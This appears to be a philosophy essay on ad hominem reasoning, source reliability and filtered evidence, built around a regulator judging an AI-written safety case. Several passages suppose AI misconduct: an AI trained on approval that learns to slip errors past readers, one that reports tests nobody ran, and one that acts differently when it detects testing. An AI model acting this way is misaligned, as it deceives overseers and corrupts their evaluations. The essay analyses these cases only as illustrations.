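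The claim that nothing relevant is missing is also open to doubt, even when every statement in the document is true. Suppose that most systems that pass two thousand trials are safe, and that this system has passed two thousand. The regulator then learns that a paid advocate chose which trials to report. The proportion of safe systems may be much lower among those whose advocates chose which trials to report. Pollock calls this kind of information a subproperty defeater. His rule is to reason from the most specific group for which one knows the relevant probability. The regulator should therefore stop using the figure for systems in general, even if she doesn't know of any particular trial that the advocate left out.

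Other information undermines the inference itself. Suppose the document argues that its list of seven hazards is complete because two separate reviews each found the same seven. If the regulator learns that one AI system carried out both reviews, their agreement is only weak evidence that the list is complete, because the system would probably miss the same hazards both times. The reviews did agree, and 87% of the pollster's respondents did say that they would vote Republican, but neither fact gives much support to the conclusion drawn from it. Only defeasible inferences can be undermined in this way, since no fact about the author can make a valid step invalid.

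The regulator can still be wrong about whether a step is valid. Suppose she works through a calculation and finds no mistake, then learns that the AI system's training rewarded it whenever readers approved of its work, including when they had overlooked an error. Her failure to find a mistake is now weaker evidence that there isn't one. Schechter, in *Rational Defeat Beyond Belief*, lists higher-order defeaters separately from rebutters and undercutters. This case fits McGrath's description of higher-order defeaters, because the doubt is about what her own belief rests on. Sturgeon's condition also applies, since the information about training matters only if she thinks she relied on her own reading. If she had accepted the calculation because a reliable program checked it, the AI system's skill at getting errors past human readers would give her no reason to doubt it.

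## When appeal to the arguer is a fallacy and when it is not

Facts about an author can undercut an argument, so citing them is sometimes a good reply. Yet logic textbooks have long classified such replies as a fallacy, the argumentum ad hominem, or argument directed at the person. Much of this conflict disappears once we consider what each reply is meant to show.

### The textbook fallacy

In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock describes the usual textbook account, in which someone answers a statement or an argument by attacking the person who made it. The attack is abusive if it alleges a fault of character or intellect, and circumstantial if it alleges a selfish motive or a dogmatic bias. In the tu quoque ("you too") version, someone answers a criticism by pointing out that the critic has done the same thing. Textbooks usually treat all three as irrelevant, because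 a good reply has to find a fault in what the opponent said.

The closely related genetic fallacy is rejecting an idea merely because of where it came from. Jason (2011), in *Does Virtue Epistemology Provide a Better Account of the Ad Hominem Argument*, gives the example of a woman who opposes a new freeway because, she says, the first freeways were in Nazi Germany. Even if she is right, that history has no bearing on whether the new freeway is a good idea. Objecting that "an AI wrote this" is often the same mistake, since it identifies where an argument came from without identifying a flaw in the argument.

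For most of its history, the phrase "ad hominem" meant arguing from what an opponent had already conceded, and John Locke still used it that way in 1689. Hitchcock thinks Richard Whately was the first to call it a fallacy, in 1826. Whately objected only to people who claimed to have proved something to everyone when they had proved it only to their opponent. By 1882 the logician W. S. Jevons was using the phrase in its modern sense of a personal attack. One of his examples was a solicitor advising a barrister with no case to abuse the plaintiff's attorney.

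Hitchcock denies that there is an ad hominem fallacy. He defines a fallacy as a fairly common mistake in reasoning that tends to deceive, and he thinks real-life personal attacks are usually either relevant or not reasoning at all. In 2006, for example, an executive of the Fur Council of Canada wrote to a newspaper that French courts had repeatedly found Brigitte Bardot, an actress campaigning against the seal hunt, guilty of inciting hatred. Hitchcock considers this relevant, since news reports attributed no arguments to Bardot and covered her appeal mainly because she was famous.

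His example of an attack that isn't reasoning comes from the Canadian parliament in 1970. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau said that a government plane would need to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic on its way to Biafra. A member named Hees replied that he had bought the plane for the government and knew it could make the flight with proper stops. Trudeau answered that it might not have to stop at all if Hees came along and breathed into the tank. The reply was rude, but Trudeau wasn't using Hees's drinking as a reason to think Hees was wrong about the plane.

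Hitchcock does find one clear case of the fallacy in Adam Smith, who said in a lecture that people as sickly as the third Earl of Shaftesbury find abstract reasoning too tiring. He also accepts that it is a mistake to call a claim false because the person making it doesn't live by it. His disagreement with the textbooks is therefore partly about how often people make this mistake, and readers still need to be able to recognise it.

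### Five kinds of reply

*In Defence of Virtue* (Aberdein 2014) distinguishes five things that people have called ad hominem. The examples in the table are invented replies to the developer of the drug-dosing system.

| What the critic does | Example | When Aberdein thinks it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Argues from the author's own commitments | "You have said that every hazard list needs an outside review, so by your own standard this one isn't finished." | Always, unless the critic makes some other mistake |
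| Denies the author's right to speak | "Developers should not be allowed to submit safety cases." | Rarely, for example where rules limit who may speak in court |
| Charges the author with inconsistency | "You call the system safe but won't use it in your own clinic." | Usually, but it can only undercut the argument |
| Rebuts the argument from the author's character | "You hide bad results, so the system is unsafe." | Only if the fault undercuts the argument and there is no good reason to think that anything else supports the conclusion |
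| Undercuts the argument from the author's character | "You hide bad results, so these trials don't show that the system is safe." | When the fault concerns how the author argues |

The last two examples cite the same fault and differ only in what the critic concludes from it. Aberdein points out that several philosophers who defend ad hominem replies accept the undercutting version and reject the rebutting one. For example, Alan Brinton says that a sound ad hominem reply to Jones is about Jones's support for a claim, not the claim itself.

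Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst are stricter. They developed pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a discussion aimed at resolving a difference of opinion, and fallacies as breaches of the rules of that discussion. According to Aberdein, they think every ad hominem is a fallacy because it amounts to saying that the other party has no right to speak.

This explains what is wrong with shouting someone down, but it is less helpful for deciding what a reader should believe. If the regulator reads all ten pages and trusts them less because of who wrote them, she hasn't silenced anyone. If she refuses to read them, the developer can complain that she has broken the rules of discussion, even if an AI system wrote them. She could follow every rule and still give the author's faults too much weight.

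### The New Zealand ambassador

Bowell and Kingsbury accept that facts about an author can count against premises a reader takes on trust, but they deny that such facts ever affect how well the premises support the conclusion.

They test this on an apparent counterexample. Someone argues that Tom probably can't speak fluent German, since he comes from New Zealand, where only 2% of people can. The argument seems strong, but if Tom is the New Zealand ambassador to Germany, the conclusion is probably false even though both premises are still true. So it seems to matter whether the arguer would have mentioned Tom's job, or would enjoy tricking us.

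Bowell and Kingsbury suggest two ways to understand the case. If the argument contains only what the person said, it gives a good reason to anyone who knows nothing else about Tom, and the arguer's character doesn't change that. Alternatively, the argument has an unstated premise, that nothing unusual about Tom bears on whether he speaks German. Someone who suspects a trick should doubt this premise, but that doubt doesn't weaken the link between the premises and the conclusion.

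Aberdein replies that dealing with unstated premises differs from judging the premises an author supplies. A reader who works out what has been left unsaid, and decides whether to believe it, is appraising the argument itself. Aberdein therefore counts Tom's case as one where the arguer's character legitimately undercuts the argument.

This disagreement makes no difference to how confident a reader should be. Suppose the person arguing is a prankster who picks a New Zealander at random half the time and deliberately picks a fluent German speaker the other half. For Bowell and Kingsbury, the unstated premise that the prankster picked Tom at random has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 98% chance that Tom is not fluent, so the conclusion has a probability of 49%. Aberdein would do the same multiplication but say that learning about the prankster reduces the support that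 the stated premises give from 98% to 49%.

More examples are unlikely to settle the matter, because anyone can turn a doubt about a defeasible step into a doubt about an added premise. Whenever an author's character seems to affect how strongly the premises support the conclusion, Bowell and Kingsbury can say that it affects an added premise instead. This makes their position hard to refute but also less informative.

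Their way of putting it does have a practical advantage, since an unstated premise gives the reader something to check. She can ask what Tom does for a living. If he is a sheep farmer who has never been abroad, she has much less reason to care whether the arguer likes playing tricks.

Aberdein also says that Bowell and Kingsbury allow character to rebut an argument but not to undercut it. This seems unfair, because they say only that we shouldn't accept a dishonest person's claim solely because that person made it, which leaves open whether the claim is true. Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, avoids the problem with a broader definition of undercutting. He counts a critic as undercutting a premise if the critic removes the reader's reason to believe it, even without giving any reason to think it false.

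### What makes an argument good

The disagreement about Tom matters more for the theory of what makes an argument good. Virtue theorists explain good arguments through the qualities of good arguers, so Aberdein wants to show that it can be legitimate to consider an author's character when judging an argument.

Another of Aberdein's examples is a 2013 tweet, posted under a version of a Labour politician's name. It said that 18 of the 29 ministers in the British cabinet were millionaires who would get a £42,000 tax cut the next day. "Millionaire" normally means someone who owns at least a million pounds, but Labour had been using it for people who earn that much in a year. The count of 18 used the first sense, while the tax cut was for people in the second. Aberdein says that a reader who knows where the tweet came from can spot this shift more easily, which seems right. But once she has spotted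 it, she can see that the argument fails because "millionaire" changes meaning, and that it would fail in the same way if a Conservative had posted it.

Gascón makes a similar point in *Virtue and arguers* about a list by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aberdein also uses. Aaronson decides which papers are worth his time by looking for ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. For example, the paper may not be typeset in TeX, the usual program for mathematics, or may not build on any earlier work. Gascón points out that these signs are less accurate than checking the proof and don't show what is wrong with it, since no proof fails because of its typesetting. He therefore doubts that an author's qualities could explain the quality of an argument. Those qualities can still be evidence of the argument's quality for a reader who can't follow the proof or has no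 time to check it.

In the later *Virtues Suffice for Argument Evaluation*, Aberdein (2023) defends the definition that an argument is good if and only if a virtuous arguer, arguing virtuously, would use it. On this definition, the actual author hardly matters. Aberdein is responding to Harvey Siegel, who says that an arguer's character is irrelevant to how well the premises support the conclusion. Aberdein also objects when another critic changes "would use" to "has used". So the argument in the regulator's ten pages is good if a virtuous arguer would have used it, even if a dishonest advocate wrote it. This is close to what Bowell and Kingsbury say about arguments that people present by accident.

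In *On the Virtue-Theoretic Approach to Argument Appraisal*, McKeon (2024) argues that the two sides are measuring different things. An argument can be good because its premises justify its conclusion, and its use can also be good because the person arguing showed honesty or care. McKeon accepts that an argument's cogency does not depend on who uses it, and compares arguments to kitchen knives. An expert chooses a knife partly because it is suitable for the cut, but her choice doesn't make it suitable. We expect a virtuous arguer to choose arguments in much the same way.

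Paglieri, in *On What Matters For Virtue Argumentation Theory* (2014), likewise thinks that the dispute over validity has distracted virtue theorists. They became interested in character because valid arguments can be poor ones. One textbook's example is the argument that Pierre and Marie Curie were both physicists, so Marie Curie was a physicist. This is valid, but it is hard to imagine anyone learning anything from it.

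McKeon's comparison helps separate what makes an argument good from what shows that it is good. A cook who can test a knife herself has little need to know who chose it. If she can't test it, an expert's choice is a reason to expect a suitable knife, but a weaker one if the expert was paid to promote that brand.

### Which faults count

Battaly (2010), in *Attacking Character*, gives a more detailed account of which faults are relevant. She thinks people can pass on knowledge only if they have it, and that certain faults prevent them from having it. The fault may be an unreliable ability, such as colour blindness or a tendency to generalise from too few cases; a settled intellectual vice, such as dogmatism; or a failure, on this occasion, to do what an open-minded person would have done.

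Battaly illustrates the last of these with a doctor who diagnoses a bacterial infection after a routine examination. Her colleagues disagree because the patient has no fever or visible signs of infection, and the tests are negative. She ignores all of this, so we can legitimately say that we shouldn't accept the diagnosis solely on her word. But knowing only that the doctor is cruel gives us no reason to doubt her diagnosis, unless moral faults bring intellectual ones with them.

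An author's motives are also irrelevant unless they affect what the author does. Battaly imagines a student who considers alternative views in her essays only because she wants good grades. If her professor cares about the truth and grades accordingly, she will still do so reliably. This suggests that an advocate's fee, or an AI system's training to win approval, is grounds for objection only if it leads the author to leave things out or get them wrong. That is more likely when the people giving approval can't tell good work from bad.

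Battaly also argues that a legitimate attack on a speaker shows only that we shouldn't believe what she says solely because she says it. It doesn't show that her claim is false or her argument invalid, and it doesn't entitle us to dismiss them. A student who is bad at philosophy might present a sound argument by luck, and classmates who can follow it could learn something from it that the student doesn't know.

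### Testimony again

Jason defends the textbooks against Christopher Johnson, who thinks that people who lack the time or skill to assess an argument can sometimes judge the arguer instead. Jason thinks criticism of a person is reasonable only if it is relevant to the question at hand. Jurors have to decide whether a witness is telling the truth, so it is relevant that the witness had been drinking, but not that the witness is gay or straight. If the owner of a road-building firm argues that a new freeway would reduce congestion, however, the question is whether to build the freeway, and Jason says we do best just to evaluate her reasons.

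He adds that people who judge the arguer because they are short of time should admit that they are "no longer evaluating someone's argument" and are only deciding whether to accept testimony. Jason worries that this could become a lazy habit, because it is almost always easier to find a fault in a person than to check an argument. He imagines an eight-year-old girl who says that a candidate will probably lose, because two polls put him eight points behind with a margin of error of three. Dismissing her argument because she is a child would be a mistake. Jason would suspend judgment until he could look up the polls.

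This distinction between argument and testimony is useful, but most real arguments contain both. The owner's claim about congestion presumably rests on a traffic forecast, and a listener who takes the forecast from her is accepting testimony. The listener also relies on her not to have left out a less favourable forecast. So her interest in the project can matter even though she is not formally testifying. Jason is right that the listener should look for an independent forecast if possible, since one would do more to settle the question than any discussion of her motives.

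Jason advises people who aren't competent to judge the evidence to consult more experts. He says a senator who knows no science and has to vote on a carbon tax should hear from at least six climatologists, and perhaps a dozen. Jason cites psychologist Ilan Yaniv, who notes that each extra opinion adds less when the experts have learned from the same sources or consulted one another.

Bondy shows that legitimate undercutting doesn't require a theory of virtue. He starts from evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified by the evidence it is based on. People are generally cooperative, so an arguer's assertion of a premise is some evidence that it is true. If we learn that the arguer reached the premise in an unreliable way, or is usually unreliable about such things, the assertion stops being evidence for it. Bondy adds that "unreliable" doesn't mean "reliably false", so this undercuts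 the premise without rebutting it.

Jason is less convinced by Battaly's claim that character can also count against the step from premises to conclusion. Authors don't normally ask readers to take their word that the premises support the conclusion. A reader who does so is, as Jason says, treating the conclusion as testimony. But this probably happens quite often with long technical documents. If an author writes on page eight that a routine calculation gives a failure rate below one in a million, and the regulator doesn't repeat the calculation, she is taking the author's word for a step. The author's competence then matters just as it would for a premise.

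Bondy also disagrees with Bowell and Kingsbury about reusing arguments. He defines a good argument as one that can justify its audience in believing the conclusion. Because audiences have different evidence, an argument that is good for one may not be good for another. For example, the ten pages might justify a regulator who knows nothing about the author in believing the conclusion, but not a colleague who has seen the author invent results.

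### A test for replies about the author

A reply about the author is legitimate if it meets two conditions. The fact it cites must bear on how reliable the author is about this kind of matter, or on how the author selected what to include. The critic must also use that fact only to reduce the support that came from the author, not to show that the conclusion is false.

Reliability and selection are matters of degree. Jason imagines someone at a hospital who has to choose between two heart doctors' recommendations and can learn only that one of the doctors is a great chess player. He says it might be reasonable to follow that doctor, but the argument "he plays chess well, so his plan is better" would still be a fallacy. In terms of probability, chess ability may be very weak evidence of medical judgment, and the mistake is to treat it as stronger evidence than it is.

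An author supports an argument by vouching for its premises and steps, and by implying that nothing important is missing. If the regulator has confirmed a premise from the hospital's records, the author's dishonesty gives her no reason to drop that premise, but it may still give her a reason to ask which other records the author left out.

The rule about falsehood has exceptions. Battaly describes a witness who always mistakes red for green and green for red. If he says that a red car left the scene, we can infer that the car was green. The earlier example of the hired advocate is similar, because developers hired advocates more often for unsafe systems. In both cases, evidence links the source to false conclusions. A critic without such evidence can take away the author's support for a conclusion but can't infer that the conclusion is false.

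This also helps to explain why Aberdein sometimes allows an argument to be rebutted by appeal to the arguer's character. He thinks we may reject a tweet's claim that 18 ministers will each get a £42,000 tax cut, because there is no independent reason to believe it. The claim was presumably unlikely before anyone tweeted it, so a reader who discounts the tweet can go back to thinking it unlikely without treating the author's faults as evidence that it is false.

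Suppose an AI system wrote the safety case for the drug-dosing system, and a critic replies, "An AI wrote this, so the dosing system isn't safe." This is a fallacy because the critic says nothing about how reliable this AI system is or how it chose what to include, and ignores any reasoning the regulator can check for herself. The critic also gives no reason to think that AI systems write safety cases more often for unsafe products than for safe ones. It would also be a mistake to say that the regulator should disregard the document because an AI wrote it, although she might reasonably read other documents first.

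Now suppose the critic says, "Auditors checked twenty of this AI system's reports and found that six described tests nobody had run, so don't accept the two thousand trials on its word." This objection is legitimate because it concerns the AI system's reliability about the kind of claim in question. It removes only the support that the AI system's report gave, so the regulator can still use the parts of the argument that don't depend on the trials.

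A more doubtful reply is, "Its training rewarded it for text that readers approved of, so its argument deserves little weight." This may bear on reliability, but how much depends on what those readers could detect. If they were good at noticing errors and omissions, the training could have made the AI system more careful, like the student whose professor grades well. If they often missed such problems, the training could have taught the system to write convincingly about things it had got wrong. The critic also doesn't say which parts of the argument are affected. The regulator has some reason to be cautious about the claim that there are only seven hazards, since readers may prefer a short, confident list to an admission that the author isn't sure. How cautious she should be about a step she has worked through herself depends on how likely she would have been to notice a mistake.

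## The view that an argument is evidence about the process that produced it

To undercut an argument, a critic needs a particular fact about its author, such as that six of the author's last twenty reports described tests nobody had run. On the third view, the source matters even before anyone finds such a fact. When the safety case arrives, the regulator learns that this source produced this text, and she can't avoid estimating how likely the source was to produce it if the dosing system is unsafe. If she takes the ten pages at face value, she is assuming that their author would rarely have written them about an unsafe system.

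### Two causes of one text

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, draw the situation as a graph in which the truth of a claim and the reliability of a source both influence what the source reports. For the safety case, the graph looks like this:

truth of the conclusion → text ← author

Whether the system is safe affects the text (the left arrow) because it is usually easier to write a convincing case for a safe system than for an unsafe one. The author also affects the text (the right arrow) because some authors can write a convincing case for almost anything. No arrow joins truth and author, so a reader who hasn't seen the text learns nothing about the system's safety from the author's name.

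That changes once she has read it. Imagine 400 dosing systems, half of them safe. Careful analysts cover 100 of the safe systems and 100 of the unsafe ones, and hired advocates cover the rest. An analyst can write a convincing case that a system is safe for 80% of the safe systems and 10% of the unsafe ones, while an advocate can do so for 80% of each kind.

| Author | Convincing cases for safe systems | Convincing cases for unsafe systems | Share that are about safe systems |
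|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 89% |
| Advocate | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 50% |
| Unknown | 160 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 64% |

A regulator who has read a convincing case and doesn't know its author should be 64% confident that the system is safe. Learning that an analyst wrote it should raise this to 89%, and learning that an advocate did should lower it to 50%. The same thing happens whenever two independent causes share an effect. Rain and a sprinkler can both wet a pavement, and if the sprinkler runs on a timer, whether it is on is not by itself evidence about the weather. But someone who finds the pavement wet and then learns that the sprinkler was on has less reason to think it rained.

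In Yudkowsky's chain, by contrast, knowing the argument made the expert irrelevant. Both graphs can be right, because Arthur knows how good the argument is, while the regulator knows only how good it looks to her, which the author's skill can affect.

Leaving out an arrow between truth and author assumes that the two are independent. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, think this is reasonable for most claims. For example, whether vaccines cause autism has no effect on how reliable a particular speaker is. They mention an exception, the claim that people suffer from confirmation bias. If it is true, the people who give evidence about it are probably less reliable. Another exception is the earlier example, in which developers hired advocates more often for unsafe systems.

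### How content and source combine

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extend their Bayesian theory of argument strength to several textbook fallacies, including circular arguments. Hahn and colleagues show that the theory can take account of the source without any new rule. The probability of getting a report if the claim is true is an average over two possibilities, that the source is reliable and that it isn't:

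P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

A second equation gives the probability of the report if the claim is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives an ordinary Bayes factor.

To see how content and source interact, suppose that an unreliable source is equally likely to make the report whether the claim is true or false. Let r be the probability that the source is reliable. Let p and q be the probabilities that a reliable source would make the report if the claim is true and if it is false. The unreliable part adds the same amount to both equations, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other:

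P(report | true) − P(report | false) = r × (p − q)

The content determines p − q, and the source determines r. Because the two are multiplied, a report provides no evidence if either is zero. An irrelevant remark isn't evidence even if it comes from a perfectly reliable source, and neither is an impressive result that its author certainly made up. If the two were added instead, a respected name would strengthen every argument by the same amount, including the bad ones. Hahn and colleagues also found an interaction between content and source in two experiments.

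A partly reliable source can therefore raise a reader's confidence only so far. Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with a source that has a 60% chance of being reliable. Suppose the reader starts out 50% confident in the claim, a reliable source would almost certainly report it if it were true, and an unreliable source would toss a coin to decide whether to report it.

| Bayes factor if the source is certainly reliable | Confidence if certainly reliable | Confidence if 60% likely to be reliable |
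|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 69% | 63% |
| 9.9 | 91% | 75% |
| 99 | 99% | 79% |
| Practically unlimited | almost 100% | 80% |

This reader's confidence can't exceed 80%, however strong the reported evidence is, because the source may have tossed a coin. If the regulator doubts that the author ran two thousand trials, a revised document reporting twenty thousand will hardly help. She would do better to find out more about the author or get the records from someone else.

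### Learning about a source from what it says

Readers often don't know how reliable a source is, and what it says can be a clue. In 2003, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a model of this in which a source either always reports the truth or answers at random. After each report, the reader revises both her confidence in the claim and her trust in the source. Merdes and colleagues compare this model with a later one by Erik Olsson.

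*The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) discusses a claim that the reader initially thinks is only 30% likely. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that the source is reliable. A reliable source would affirm the claim only if the claim were true, while an unreliable source would affirm it half the time. If the source affirms the claim, her confidence in the claim should rise from 30% to 56%, but her trust in the source should fall from 50% to about 38%, because an unreliable source was more likely to affirm such an unlikely claim. If she had started out 90% confident in the claim, the same report would have raised her trust to 64%.

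If a second, independent source that she initially trusted equally also affirms the unlikely claim, her confidence in the claim rises to 79% and her trust in the first source recovers to 53%. Madsen and colleagues point out that agreement is weaker evidence when the sources share a background, as when both are economists who trained at the same poor school. In the extreme case, where the two sources are either both reliable or both random, the second report raises her confidence in the claim to only 68%.

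Under this model, a reader who starts with a false belief will lose trust in the sources that contradict it, including accurate ones. Bovens and Hartmann's model also cannot represent a source that systematically says the opposite of the truth. Olsson's can, but a reader who follows it can mistake an honest source for a liar and then treat each of its claims as evidence that the claim is false. After simulating both models, Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither explains how we can learn which sources to trust when we have little to go on except our prior beliefs and what the sources tell us.

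An argument usually gives a reader more evidence than a bare claim does. Hahn and colleagues suggest that we think a new acquaintance has more expertise if their argument is thorough and well organised. Mistakes should have the opposite effect, so if the regulator finds an arithmetic error on page eight, she should also trust page three less. But thoroughness is a good sign of expertise only if non-experts find it hard to imitate.

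### The clever arguer

A source can also mislead without saying anything false. *Filtered Evidence*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

Yudkowsky's example is an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour B. One sign is B's blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The signs listed are all real, but the arguer has left out every sign that favours box A.

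In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky asks what a buyer should do with such a page. If she can examine the boxes, she can add up all the signs herself. If she can't, and she treats each reported sign as though she had come across it by chance, an arguer with enough signs to choose from could convince her of anything. Yudkowsky answers that when she reads that box B has a blue stamp, she should update on the fact that a speaker who follows a particular rule chose to tell her so.

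Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. He says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which tosses to report. Here are three possible rules and what follows from each.

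| The speaker's rule | Bayes factor for a coin that favours heads | Confidence that it favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Report tosses 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show | 8 | 89% |
| Report three heads at random, if there are at least three | about 1.4 | 59% |
| Report every head | 1/16 | 6% |

Under the first rule, each head doubles the odds. Under the second, the report shows only that there were at least three heads, which is very likely with either coin. Under the third, the speaker's silence about the other seven tosses means they all came up tails. The usual advice to switch doors in the Monty Hall puzzle also depends on the host's rule. If he opens a door only when the contestant's first choice was right, she should keep that choice.

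A hired arguer's convincing case can still be weak evidence for its conclusion, even though which conclusion they defend depends mainly on who paid more. A contributor to LessWrong argued in 2023 that making a convincing argument takes some work, and that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources can't do it. A convincing case is therefore more likely if the claim is true. The contributor thought that if clever people could argue equally well for true and false claims, the fault would lie with readers who were convinced by the wrong things.

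This reply seems right about a buyer who can't see the boxes. A buyer who has already examined every sign learns nothing from the arguer, who knows no more than she does. Everyone else has to compare the case with what a motivated arguer could be expected to find. If a prosecutor produces ten witnesses and camera footage, the prosecutor's motive hardly matters once someone has confirmed that the evidence is genuine. If the best the prosecutor can offer is that the accused once got into a fight at school, the jury should probably think guilt less likely than it did before.

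Yudkowsky also warns against citing filtering to dismiss any argument one dislikes. Someone annoyed by a contrary argument has usually followed the dispute and knows the best points on their own side, so they have no reason to suppose that their opponent is hiding more facts that support it. Filtered evidence is most dangerous to someone who is new to a question and has heard only one side. Courts deal with this by having someone argue each side, in the hope that, for every relevant fact, one of them will have a motive to present it. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as having one curious investigator when there are only two possible answers, but many real questions have more than two.

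### Counting the attempts

An author can also filter whole arguments, by writing many drafts and submitting only the one that looks best. Suppose, as before, that a single attempt yields a convincing text with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. A source makes n independent attempts and shows the reader one success. If the claim is true, all n attempts fail with probability 0.2ⁿ, and if it is false, they all fail with probability 0.9ⁿ. The Bayes factor for being shown a convincing text is therefore

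(1 − 0.2ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if true | Chance of at least one success if false | Bayes factor | Confidence, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 41% | about 2.4 | 71% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 88% | about 1.14 | 53% |

The reader sees the same text however many drafts the source wrote. If the source chose it from twenty attempts, it gives her almost no evidence for the claim, because the source would probably have had something convincing to show even if the claim were false. This can happen without anyone lying, and the source may not know that the chosen draft is flawed. Training an AI system on readers' approval could select arguments in a similar way, since it favours whatever convinced earlier readers.

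Real attempts are rarely independent. If an author's later drafts succeed or fail exactly when the first does, twenty drafts are no more likely to produce a success than one, and the factor stays at 8. Most authors' drafts are probably partly dependent on one another, so a reader can't work out how much to discount the final draft from the number of drafts alone.

She would learn far more if she also saw the unsuccessful attempts. Suppose the source makes five independent attempts and shows her all of them. If four are convincing, the Bayes factor is about 900 in favour of the claim. If only one is, the factor is about 1/50, since the source would normally have succeeded more often if the claim were true. A reader who sees one success and doesn't ask about the other attempts can't tell these cases apart.

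### What an author leaves out

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, study the case of a mathematics teacher who writes a university reference for a pupil and says only that he is punctual and polite. Both remarks are favourable, but most readers would think less of the pupil's mathematics. On their account, the important evidence is the teacher's silence about his mathematics, which counts against the pupil if the teacher would be more likely to stay silent about a bad mathematician than a good one.

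The account applies to a source that is well informed, wants to help and won't lie. The same letter would show little if it came from a tutor who meets the pupil once a term, because that tutor might know nothing about his mathematics. Mentioning punctuality does no harm if the letter has already praised the pupil's proofs. An omission from a safety case is likewise more worrying if the author must have known about the matter. If the developer's own engineers wrote the document and it doesn't mention what happens when a sensor fails, the regulator should suspect that the answer is unfavourable, whereas an outside author might not have thought of it.

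Economists have studied how authors behave when they expect readers to reason like this. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who knows several facts about a product and wants to sell as much as possible. He may withhold facts but can't misreport them. Milgrom proves that if the buyer draws sensible conclusions from what the salesman reports and withholds, the salesman will disclose everything relevant to the purchase.

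Suppose a product has a certified quality score from 1 to 10, which the seller may show or hide. A seller with a 10 will show it. Buyers can then infer that a hidden score is at most 9, so a seller with a 9 does better by showing it too. The same reasoning applies to an 8 and to each lower score, until only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing it. Similarly, in Milgrom's model, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman has no reason to withhold it.

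This suggests that a regulator could learn everything a paid advocate knows by treating every gap as bad news. But the result holds only if the advocate can't make false reports, communication costs nothing, and the regulator can tell when something is missing. The last condition is demanding because, as Milgrom says, it amounts to assuming that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." A regulator could come closer to meeting it by making developers register each trial before they run it, so that she knows how many results to expect.

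Limited attention also weakens the result. Milgrom shows that when a buyer can take in only some of the facts, the salesman may report just the most favourable ones. If the developer has results from a hundred trials and the regulator has time to study only ten, she should expect to see the best ten and assume that the other ninety are no better than the worst of those ten.

Silence is also harder to interpret when the author may have nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests of a product sometimes give no clear result. He tells the buyer if he learns that the product is good but says nothing if he learns that it is bad, so she can't distinguish him from an honest seller whose tests were inconclusive. She therefore thinks somewhat better of a bad product than she should, and some information always stays hidden. The regulator has the same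 problem if she doesn't know whether the developer ever tested for sensor failure.

### Knowing the filter

All these calculations require the reader to know how the source selects what to show. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012) gives an example in which an argument counts for or against its conclusion depending on what the reader knows about this selection. Arguments for a claim have an average quality of 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. An arguer presents his four best, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07.

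If those four are all he has, they support the claim with a Bayes factor of about 2.3. But any argument he has held back must score below 1.07. An argument has a 54% chance of scoring that low if the claim is true and a 73% chance if it is false, so each one he holds back multiplies the factor by about 0.74. If he chose his four from six, the factor is 1.29, and the arguments still support the claim slightly. If he chose them from ten, it is 0.40, and a reader who began at 50% should drop to 29%, because someone who searched that hard for arguments for a true claim would probably have found better ones.

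A reader who doesn't know the filter can average over the possibilities. Suppose the regulator thinks it equally likely that the author wrote one draft or twenty. The probability that she sees a convincing text is then 0.90 if the system is safe and about 0.49 if it isn't, which gives a Bayes factor of about 1.8 and a confidence of 65% that the system is safe. This is closer to the 53% for twenty drafts than to the 89% for one, because a convincing text is more likely to reach her if the author wrote twenty drafts, so receiving one is evidence that there were twenty.

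But it can be very hard to list the possible filters and work out what each implies. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that this creates a mathematical problem for the Bayesian approach. The essay builds on earlier work about "trolling" mathematicians, in which someone manipulates a reasoner's confidence in a statement by choosing which true theorems to prove. In discussing the essay, Demski agreed with a reader that to update perfectly on a statement, a listener has to know why the speaker made it, which in the worst case means knowing everything the speaker will say in future. The problem can arise even if one of the listener's hypotheses describes the speaker perfectly.

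A correct description of the process isn't enough, because real readers, unlike a textbook Bayesian reasoner, don't know everything that follows from each hypothesis. The regulator might have a complete copy of an AI system's code and still be unable to work out how often it would write a convincing case for an unsafe device. I don't think this makes the approach useless, because she could ask the system for safety cases about devices she already knows to be unsafe and count how many seem convincing. That would give her a rough figure for this kind of device, though it might mislead her if the system behaved differently when it could tell she was testing it.

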